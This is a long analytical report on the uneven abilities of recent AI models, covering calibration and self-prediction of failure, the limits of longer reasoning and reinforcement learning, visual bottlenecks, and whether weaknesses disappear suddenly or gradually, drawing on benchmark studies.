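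The theory also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A student who guesses in an exam can still admit afterwards that it was a guess. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models stated their confidence separately, and claiming 95% instead of 20% did not raise their accuracy scores, so something else must have raised their stated confidence. In a chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after it had learned to imitate text and less so after reinforcement learning. That points to the later training as a cause, though not to test scores in particular.

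A threshold also works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right on each question. The hypothetical model that always reports 70% confidence would answer every question at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. The new rule would reward models for better distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, but it doesn't give developers a way to build such models.

Others doubt that hallucinations can ever disappear. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can answer every possible question correctly. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucinating by answering only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise saying "I don't know". The two claims seem compatible, since a system can avoid false statements without being able to answer every question.

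### Do agents recognise their own failures?

In the Princeton study of agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models did particularly well on both τ-bench and GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but it did not improve noticeably on GAIA, the more open-ended test for general assistants, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones.

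An agent's calibration can improve even if it gets no better at distinguishing its successes from its failures. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 50 points if it succeeds on 40% of its tasks and 10 points if it succeeds on 80%, but its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Rising accuracy therefore probably accounts for some of the gains in calibration, though Rabanser and colleagues may be right that the gains suggest developers deliberately trained for it.

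The improvement in discrimination on τ-bench is less certain than the improvement in calibration because the study used only 26 of the benchmark's tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would fail the equivalent of about five tasks, which is very few to compare with its successes. GAIA has 165 tasks, so the lack of progress there is more informative.

### Forecasts before a task

An agent that can predict that it will fail a task can leave it to someone else. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They switched off reasoning so that models could not solve a task before making the forecast. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and more capable models were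 generally no better on either measure, but Claude models improved on both.

A second experiment tested whether experience of failure helps. The model received nine offers in a row, each for a coding task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. It could accept or decline each offer, and it saw the results of its earlier attempts. Barkan and colleagues picked the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. On average, a model that accepted every offer would earn nothing, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per offer.

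GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and earned about nothing. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it hadn't become better at telling easy tasks from hard ones. It had some ability to do this from the start, but that was of little use while it accepted too many offers. All the models chose fairly rationally given their forecasts, but they earned less than they could have because those forecasts were too high. Every model still put its average chance of success above 50%, despite failing about half the time.

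### Forecasts during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used longer programming tasks, requiring changes to about four files on average. For each of 100 tasks, one copy of a model did the work and other copies estimated its chance of success. One copy saw only the task and the existing code, others saw part of the work, and the rest reviewed the finished code. None of them could run tests. The table gives the average estimate, with AUROC in brackets.

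| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the task | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.62 → 0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

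The arrow in the last row marks the fall in GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC, from 0.62 before the task to 0.55 when it looked for bugs.

An agent that always said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Every set of forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected before or after a task scored worse, from 0.26 when Claude Opus 4.5 searched for bugs to 0.77 when Gemini 3 Pro made its forecasts before starting.

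Seeing the finished code didn't make the forecasts more accurate. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the task than in an ordinary review afterwards. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but seeing the code clearly brought no large benefit. A plausible solution may distract a reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on a setting name it couldn't look up. A copy that reviewed the finished code found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the code failed.

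Halfway through its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 closely resembled the hypothetical model that always forecasts 70%. Its forecasts were only 10 points too high on average, but its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Its confidence fell during 97% of tasks, by similar amounts whether it later succeeded or failed.

Barkan and colleagues had found the opposite trend in an experiment on 499 programming tasks, where the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for a forecast, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and told it to look for signs of confusion. In Barkan's experiment, reasoning models forecast no better than models without reasoning, and some did worse.

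### Why better calibration isn't enough

Calibration is the easier of the two abilities to fix, because a user can correct a model's forecasts using a record of its past results. If an agent's forecasts of success average 73% but it succeeds 35% of the time, the user can scale the forecasts down. Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts with a simple fitted formula, which reduced the calibration error of its ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01.

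Such a formula changes the forecasts but not their order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. A manager could learn from the corrected forecasts that about a third of the agent's work is good, but would get little help in finding that third. Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs had much the same effect, lowering its confidence by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. Confidence fell more on failures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which would help separate bad work from good, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference.

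Calibration has therefore improved, although higher accuracy explains some of the gain. Discrimination has improved in some cases, such as on τ-bench and among the Claude models on short coding tasks, but not consistently. The Princeton study includes models up to mid-2026, but the two forecasting studies stop at late 2025, so neither shows how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 can predict its own failures.

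People may be no better at predicting when they will be wrong. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which language models usually matched or beat people at predicting which trivia questions and drawing puzzles they would get right. Nobody has made the same comparison on the long programming tasks in Barkan's experiments, where human forecasts would be far more expensive to collect.

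## Why did longer reasoning help some abilities more than others?

No single explanation fits all five weaknesses, but longer reasoning helps most when a model can write a problem down, notice a mistake in its own text and try again. This works well in mathematics and code, where programs that check the answers also make training cheaper. Longer reasoning helps less when a model has misread a picture, overlooked a detail or lost its earlier observations, because writing more doesn't supply the missing information.

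### Changing only the reasoning effort

The cleanest experiments change only how long a model reasons. In Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning helped less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A lack of room for improvement can't explain this difference, because Kelly and colleagues found that most wrong answers were visual.

Guo and colleagues tested three models on Humanity's Sixth Sense at different effort settings and reported scores for 11 groups of questions. The table averages the group scores without weighting them by group size, so its figures can differ from the overall scores by a few points.

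| Model | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 46% | 47% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 44% | 45% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 40% | – | – |

Only GPT-6 Astra benefited much from longer reasoning, and two thirds of its gain came between medium and high effort. On questions about whether something is within reach, it scored 22% at both medium and maximum effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63% on those questions at medium effort, so something other than reasoning length must explain the difference.

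Results for single groups are noisy, so the averages are more trustworthy than any one rise or fall. GPT-6 Astra's score for working out what happened before a scene fell by 14 points between high and extra high effort, but in a group of average size, with about 47 questions, a drop that large is only about seven answers.

Additional video frames and Claude Code's image tools, which gave models more visual information, helped more than extra effort did. The Claude models also reasoned for much longer with those tools, which may explain part of the gain. But across the harnesses, gains were largest where the evidence was visible in the picture. Scores rose 31 points for spotting patterns, compared with 5 for judging what is within reach. Longer reasoning alone does not obviously explain that difference.

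A similar result appeared on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial memory, in a model without reasoning training. Asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to think step by step slightly lowered its average score. Having it first place the objects on a simple grid improved its judgement of relative distances by about ten points. The grid gave the model a layout to refer to, which a chain of sentences doesn't provide.

### What models do with the extra text

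*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The study covered 15 small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o labelled 15,282 responses for behaviours and failures. Reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for ordinary models. They also considered alternatives much more often.

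Nyandwi and colleagues looked at responses that contained at least one failure, such as an invalid inference, a skipped step or an invented visual detail. They then calculated a recovery rate, the share of these responses that still reached the right answer.

| Test | Content | Recovery rate, reasoning models | Recovery rate, ordinary models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics in text | 40.8% | 17.8% |
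| VisualPuzzles | Puzzles in pictures | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in 14 fields | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU | College questions with images | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 | Logic in text | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Reasoning models recovered more than twice as often in written mathematics, which fits the large gains on AIME. An algebra mistake often leads to a contradiction later in the solution, and a model that tries another route can find the mistake. Reasoning models also recovered more often on picture puzzles but less often on written logic, so the table doesn't divide neatly into text and pictures. Nyandwi and colleagues think quick recognition of an argument's form is enough for written logic.

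The recovery rates are also based on different mistakes for each model. A reasoning model that avoids simple errors is left with mostly difficult ones, which lowers its rate. And models of this size may behave differently from GPT-6 Astra.

Reasoning training helped models less in judging how confident to be. The reasoning models expressed doubt several times as often, but their doubt hardly helped predict whether an answer was right. One small model attempted each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. Its attempts with expressed doubt were as accurate as its other attempts at the same problem, while attempts in which it corrected itself were 27 percentage points more accurate than those in which it didn't.

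GPT-4o also labelled whether a model's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning. On MATH-500, the two matched in 66% of reasoning models' responses and 68% of ordinary models' responses. Responses with well-matched confidence were almost always correct, compared with 20% to 27% of the rest. However, GPT-4o could see the correct answer, so it may have exaggerated this difference by labelling a model overconfident simply because it was wrong.

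### Were the other abilities harder to reward?

One explanation is that models improved at tasks developers could easily score and reward. A program can check thousands of short mathematics answers in seconds, but one attempt at a long task may take hours, and no program can decide whether someone in a video looks embarrassed. The best evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, in which rewards for mathematics, code and logic produced large gains in those areas while the model remained limited at writing.

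The training method also explains why long tasks are expensive to learn from. In DeepSeek's recipe, the model learns nothing from a question if its 16 responses all earn the same reward. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the share of groups that contain both successes and failures is:

useful share = 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
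| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful share of groups | 15% | 56% | Almost 100% | 56% | 15% |

An agent that completes a task once in 100 attempts therefore learns nothing from 85% of its groups, each of which requires 16 long runs. The same is true of a task it completes 99 times in 100, which may be one reason occasional errors on easy questions survive training. Both problems make training less efficient but don't prevent learning, and developers can reduce them with larger groups, partial credit or tasks of intermediate difficulty.

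The availability of a checker can't fully explain why some abilities improved more than others, however. Clock faces with known times are easy to generate, yet GPT-5.2 read only 15% of ClockBench's clocks correctly. A program also checks every answer in the Spatial Competence Benchmark, and a physics simulator determined the answers in DominoBench. Perhaps developers didn't train on such tasks. But training on synthetic clocks didn't help models read real ones, which suggests that an easily computed reward is of limited use without realistic and varied examples.

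Confidence is an even clearer exception. A program that has the right answer can compute a Brier score for a model's stated confidence as easily as it can mark the answer right or wrong, so developers could have rewarded accurate confidence all along. The ordinary reward favours guessing because of what developers chose to reward, not because confidence is hard to measure.

### Does the problem arise before reasoning begins?

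A language model can't reason well about a picture if the relevant information never reaches it. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small network translates these into a form the language model can process. The language model then writes the reasoning and the answer. The encoder may fail to capture a detail, or the language model may receive the detail but fail to use it.

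Stephanie Fu and colleagues separated these possibilities in the 2025 paper *Hidden in plain sight*. They tested vision encoders directly on tasks such as judging depth and matching a point in one image to the same point in another, then gave the same tasks to complete multimodal models built on those encoders. The complete models did much worse, often close to chance, even though the encoders had captured the necessary information. Further tests pointed to the language model as the main bottleneck.

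*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also describes models that underuse the visual information their encoders capture and rely on language priors (expectations learned from text). For example, a model could answer that a banana is yellow without using the image, and be wrong when the banana is green. The paper argues for studying visual information inside the language model as well, because the language model keeps processing the image after the encoder finishes.

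If a model first assumes that a banana in an image is yellow, it can reason at greater length from that assumption without checking the image again. It can then miss the mistake when it checks its work, because a misread image may leave no trace in the text.

Huang and colleagues, who found that models rarely look for evidence the question doesn't mention, point to a different cause. When asked, even models with under 7 billion parameters recognised 99.7% of the relevant objects. Their knowledge of those objects' properties was weaker, at 75%, but larger models did better. Larger models could therefore recognise the objects and had most of the knowledge they needed, but didn't reliably start searching. Huang and colleagues doubt that zooming tools can fully solve this, because a model has to decide where to look before it can zoom in.

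Their account is compatible with that of Fu and colleagues. Naming an ID card requires much less visual detail than measuring a bottle against it, and a model could pass the recognition test even if its language component made poor use of exact sizes and positions.

Models can also fail to use their visual abilities when a task has no picture. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares language models before and after developers coupled them to a vision encoder. The main analysis covers Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral models, which did better on tasks presented as images than on the same tasks presented as text. They could handle the tasks visually but failed to use visual representations for the text versions. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, can help. The study required models that did better with images, so it provides little evidence about models with weaker vision,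 such as LLaVA, which didn't meet that condition.

Poor use of visual information can't explain all of these failures. In DominoBench, replacing the drawing with exact coordinates hardly helped the Claude 5.5 models. The agents that failed to improve at Earthborne Rangers were reading cards and text. Overconfidence also appears in coding and trivia tasks, which don't involve images.

### Do models lose what they have learned?

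A deployed language model normally doesn't change with experience, whereas a person who practises a game remembers what worked. The model can use what it learned only if that is in the text it can still see or in notes it reads later.

The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by making two changes to the harness's memory. In ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra, medium effort with a good memory scored 36 points higher than maximum effort with a poor one, and cost less. The robot experiments support the same explanation, since Astra succeeded far more often when it kept its records between rounds.

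A model with a memory may not use it well. Epoch AI's first agents for playing Earthborne Rangers could take notes but kept choosing the same kinds of deck, so they had nothing to record about the alternatives. Memory also doesn't help with a single question about a photograph that stays in view, and many spatial reasoning errors occur on such questions.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen existing abilities?

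Reasoning training may mainly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce occasionally. If so, abilities that were almost absent beforehand would gain little. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for this view in 2025, after comparing base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards in mathematics, code and visual reasoning.

The trained models did better than the base models when each had one attempt at a problem. With many attempts, often hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems. Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, and that after training it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the others. Given hundreds of attempts at each problem, the base model would solve nearly all of them, while the trained model would still solve only 80%.

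| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 5% | Almost 100% |
| Trained model | 80% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve a narrower range of problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied made good solutions more likely but did not create new kinds of reasoning. They found that learning from a stronger model's written solutions, however, could add abilities the base model lacked.

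One objection is that allowing many attempts also rewards luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read a small sample of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found them mostly genuine. Xumeng Wen and colleagues responded with a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems however many attempts each had. However, the measure relies on a language model to judge the reasoning, which introduces errors.

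Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia also challenged the conclusion, by training a model for longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model was small, and its developers had already taught it to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, so some of the new ability may have been latent.

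These results make a strict version of the sharpening view unlikely. A weaker version is still plausible, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. How much reinforcement learning can improve a model would then depend on the base model, the length of training and whether there are easier tasks to build on.

If reinforcement learning is good at turning occasional success into regular success, as the sharpening view holds, it should be able to make models more reliable. On Humanity's First Exam, the top five models could pass every family of questions in at least one of several attempts, so their failures there are the kind it should be able to remove. The sharpening view doesn't easily explain why models remained overconfident, however, since lowering a stated probability requires no new skill.

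### Which gaps would targeted training close?

The explanations lead to different expectations about what would help. In the table, targeted training means further training on the weak ability itself.

| Weakness | Best-supported explanation | Likely effect of targeted training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing long tasks | Successful attempts are rare and expensive at first | Large where a program can check the result, smaller where success depends on judgement |
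| Seeing and reasoning about space | Language models underuse visual information | Large if the encoder has captured the information, small if it hasn't |
| Predicting physical events | Too little relevant ability for rewards to strengthen | Uncertain; video or simulation may have to come first |
| Learning unfamiliar environments | Poor memory and weak exploration | Better note-taking and exploration, though a better harness can work immediately |
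| Judging the chance of being right | Rewards for correct answers ignore confidence | Better calibration, with less certain gains in discrimination |

The entry for physical prediction rests on the least evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on DominoBench when Ferrara wrote out the calculation. The model may lack the method, or it may have the method but seldom use it. Reinforcement learning should help more in the second case. Giving models hundreds of attempts at each drawing and checking their calculations would help tell the two apart. Checking only the yes-or-no verdict on each person would be useless, because a model could guess it.

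Which part of a vision model developers should train depends on where the fault is. Fu and colleagues got the largest improvements by further training the language model, rather than the vision encoder or the network connecting the two, as one would expect if the language model receives the visual information but doesn't use it. More training can't recover information that a picture doesn't contain, so if a single photograph gives no clue to how far away a light bulb is, the model needs another view.

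A higher score after targeted training also doesn't guarantee a broader ability. As with the synthetic clocks, practice on puzzle games could teach a model the common mechanics without making it better at discovering new ones. Only tests on examples that differ in kind from the training material can show how much of the gap has closed.

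## Do AI weaknesses disappear suddenly or gradually?

AI weaknesses have disappeared both suddenly and gradually. The best score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. Over a longer period, the length of tasks that agents can reliably finish grew fairly steadily, while calibration on Humanity's Last Exam barely changed between August 2025 and February 2026. A single weakness can therefore disappear within months, but there is much less evidence that many disappear at the same time. Some of the apparent suddenness also comes from how tests score models.

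### Why some people expect sudden closure

The simplest argument is that weaknesses have closed quickly before, as on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath's hardest tier.

In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick, who helped introduce the term "jagged frontier", explains sudden improvements with the idea of a "reverse salient". He borrows it from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that a single problem often held back a whole electrical system. Mollick argues that AI companies concentrate on such problems, and that when they fix one, everything that depended on it improves at once.

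Mollick's example is slide decks. Models could already plan a good presentation, but they had to build it by writing code because image generators couldn't draw a readable slide. Google's Nano Banana Pro then let them draw each slide as a single image. The ability to make attractive slides appeared suddenly, although only one component had improved. Similarly, better memory settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games.

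Mollick expects more sudden advances, but he doesn't conclude that all weaknesses will disappear. He says each advance so far has left other tasks that need people. In a 2026 talk, he described reasoning models as a sudden change in the shape of the frontier of what AI can do, but added that the frontier mostly expands steadily.

Tomas Pueyo, whose view Mollick reports and disputes, thinks the unevenness of AI's abilities will stop mattering because, if AI improves quickly and human ability stays roughly fixed, AI will eventually surpass humans even at the things it does worst. This could happen even if the gap between a model's best and worst abilities doesn't narrow.

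The most far-reaching argument for sudden change is that once AI systems can do AI research, they can find and fix whatever models are still bad at. The remaining gaps would then close in quick succession. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* traces this argument to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, says many people she talks to hold some version of this view, though she doubts it. Her clearest example is a chart from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and extends the same line to an automated AI researcher. A single line cannot represent a system that is as capable as a researcher in some respects and only as capable as a preschooler in others.

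### Does one general ability drive all the scores?

AI weaknesses would be more likely to disappear together if one underlying ability determined how well models do at everything. Benchmark scores give this idea some support. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model that is good at coding is usually good at other things too.

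Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second component accounted for much less, and models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude.

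Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because companies work on all of them at once. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and the resulting models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

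The correlations also overstate how closely the abilities are related, because the data include models released years apart. Epoch AI points out that such models differ on almost any task, so even abilities with little in common correlate highly. Many models also have no scores on many of the tests. For the component analysis, Epoch AI filled these gaps using the scores of similar models, which may make the common pattern look stronger.

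Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to reduce the effect of time by analysing models from different periods separately, using four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation. Its share fell to 80% in the next six months and to 64% after reasoning models arrived.

That fall would fit the idea that reasoning training made abilities less correlated, but the last period includes only four models. Krakauer says there isn't enough data to confirm a second factor. Models also scored near the maximum on some of the tests, which leaves little real variation to analyse. Other researchers have found from one to three underlying abilities, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to changing sets of models and too narrow a range of tests.

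Two gaps between models and humans can close at different times even when scores on the two tests are highly correlated. Five models have taken both Blueprint-Bench 2, the floor-plan test, and Humanity's Sixth Sense, which tests inferences from pictures. The models rank in almost the same order on both, with a correlation of 0.9. But Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 87% of the human score on Blueprint-Bench 2 and 48% on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

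### How the five weaknesses changed

The table uses one test per weakness that several models have taken. For calibration error, lower is better.

| Weakness | Test | First score | Latest score | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing long tasks | METR's 80% time horizon | 20 min (o3, April 2025) | About 1 h 10 min (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Steady |
| Seeing and reasoning about space | ClockBench | 12% (o3, April 2025) | 50.6% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | Abrupt |
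| Predicting physical events | DominoBench, the person whose fate changes | 60% (Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025) | 75% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Abrupt at OpenAI, little changed at Anthropic |
| Learning unfamiliar environments | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.51% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Abrupt |
| Judging the chance of being right | Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam | Above 70% (all models, early 2025) | 46% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Little changed since August 2025 |

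Progress on long tasks looks steady only over a year or more. The 80% horizon hardly grew in the second half of 2025, then more than doubled. Over longer periods, models become reliable at any given task gradually. According to the forum post *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), which takes its figures from METR's charts, GPT-4 succeeded on 29% of four-minute tasks and Claude Mythos Preview, three years later, on 99%.

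Whether weaknesses in spatial ability disappear suddenly or gradually depends on the test. Clock reading hardly improved until GPT-5.4, while the best score on Blueprint-Bench 2 rose fairly steadily until it matched the human score.

Calibration improved before August 2025, but the most accurate model six months later was no better calibrated. No one has measured discrimination in the leading models of late 2026.

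GPT-6 Astra provides the best evidence that different weaknesses can shrink together. It did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at playing unfamiliar games, predicting chain reactions, drawing inferences from pictures and controlling a robot, and these gains all came within a few months. If every new model improved this broadly, the deep explanation would be hard to reject.

Other models from the same period didn't match Astra's gains. GPT-6 Sol barely beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Sixth Sense, and Claude Opus 5.5 improved on it but not at predicting chain reactions. Something specific to Astra's size or training seems to have mattered, but OpenAI hasn't said what.

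Some weaknesses have lasted across many generations of models and several companies. In 24 months of data on agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar overall reliability, so the slow progress wasn't limited to one company. Difficulty with perception is much older. Morris and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, named after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that perception takes far more computation than high-level reasoning. Machine vision has improved enormously since then, but it still lags behind AI's ability in mathematics.

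### How scoring makes steady progress look sudden

If each new model answers ten percentage points more questions correctly than the last, and every answer is independent, scores still rise unevenly under three strict scoring rules, as the table shows.

| Correct on a single attempt | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4 attempts correct (pass^4) | 6% | 13% | 24% | 41% | 66% | 100% |
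| All 16 attempts correct | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 19% | 100% |
| Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Under the 16-attempt rule, the first four models all score near zero, although the first gets 50% of its answers right and the fourth gets 80%. The last model scores 81 points higher than the one before it. Humanity's First Exam uses this rule for its main score, and the same numbers apply to a 16-step task in which any mistake means failure.

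Outcome consistency can also make steady progress look at first like a decline in reliability. An agent that fails every time scores 1. As the agent improves, its score falls to 0 at a 50% success rate, then rises again.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appeared in larger language models but not smaller ones and couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these sudden jumps in ability could result from how researchers chose to score the models.

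Schaeffer and colleagues examined arithmetic in GPT-3 models of different sizes. When only a completely correct answer counted, accuracy stayed near zero and then rose sharply with size. When the same outputs were scored by how many characters were wrong, they showed gradual improvement. A five-digit answer whose digits are each independently correct with probability p is entirely correct with probability p^5, so small gains per digit can produce a late jump in accuracy. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image models by choosing strict scores.

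Wei objected that the strict score is often the one that matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, even with smooth scores, models did no better than chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a threshold. Strict scoring therefore explains some jumps but probably not all.

Schaeffer's argument is most useful for forecasting. A smooth score can show that a model is approaching success while its strict score is still zero. Wei's objection is right about practical consequences, because an agent that completes 15 steps of a 16-step job may be worth very little until it can do the last one. But the dispute was about models of different sizes. Successive commercial models also differ in their training and tools, which can produce real jumps.

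ARC-AGI-3 allows a rough check of how much scoring contributed. Its rule squares an agent's efficiency relative to people, so taking the square root reverses the distortion. If each model had finished every level with the same efficiency, the record scores of 2026 would convert as follows:

| | March | Early July | Late July | September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official score | 0.51% | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
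| Implied efficiency | 7% | 28% | 55% | 79% |

The conversion is approximate because the early models failed many levels outright. It makes the rise look more even, with gains of 21 to 27 points at each step. But a rise from 7% to 79% in six months is still very fast, so the rapid improvement isn't just an effect of squaring.

No other score would settle what counts as a sudden change. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that we have no scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability. For example, someone who scores six out of ten in mathematics isn't 50% better at it than someone who scores four. Any claim about how quickly a weakness disappears has to specify a measure, and the most useful measures describe what people can rely on a system to do.

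### A late start at the same rate

A weakness can also seem to persist and then vanish even if the underlying ability improves at a constant rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides the best evidence, with estimates of time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. For software, competition mathematics and scientific questions, 50% horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, where an agent operates websites or a desktop, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

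A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings. If both horizons double every four months, computer use is just under two years behind, which matches METR's estimate of about two years.

The following invented example shows how such a delay affects scores on a test of one-hour tasks. It uses METR's success curve with a slope β of 1. The time horizons in both fields double every four months, and one starts out 64 times as long as the other.

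| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading field, horizon | 64 min | 8.5 h | 68 h | 546 h |
| Leading field, test score | 52% | 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Lagging field, horizon | 1 min | 8 min | 64 min | 8.5 h |
| Lagging field, test score | 2% | 12% | 52% | 90% |

In the first year, the gap in scores widens from 50 points to 78. In the second, the lagging field's score rises by 40 points. The underlying rate is the same in both years, but the test can't register improvement until the horizon approaches the length of its tasks. An observer who saw only the first year's scores could reasonably conclude that the lagging field had hit an obstacle.

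METR's evidence for this pattern in computer use is limited. OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, was the only benchmark of its kind in the study. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as in software tasks. Part of the gap may also have come from an unusual problem, inaccurate mouse clicks, to which OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of failures. METR also warns that people may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect quick progress.

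There is little later data. On its tracker in September 2026, METR still described the trends in other fields as similar but at very different levels. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best systems solved just over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, which take people a median of 112 seconds. If the horizon was about two minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four months, it should have reached about 45 minutes by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 can't confirm this because it includes partial credit.

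Other fields improve at different rates. METR estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubles about every 20 months. Horizons on software tasks that double every four months would pull further ahead of self-driving by a factor of about five each year.

Time horizons don't make sense as a measure of some abilities. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a drop of only 15 points on videos at least 15 times as long. Predicting where a falling light bulb will land is a short task, but models still find it hard. A late start may explain the history of computer use, but probably not why models misjudge depth or overstate their confidence.

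### Crashing waves or a rising tide?

The sudden rise in the example depends on success falling steeply as tasks get longer. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found that it falls much less steeply for ordinary office work. They had 41 language models attempt concrete examples of 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience of each task then made over 60,000 ratings of whether a manager would accept the result.

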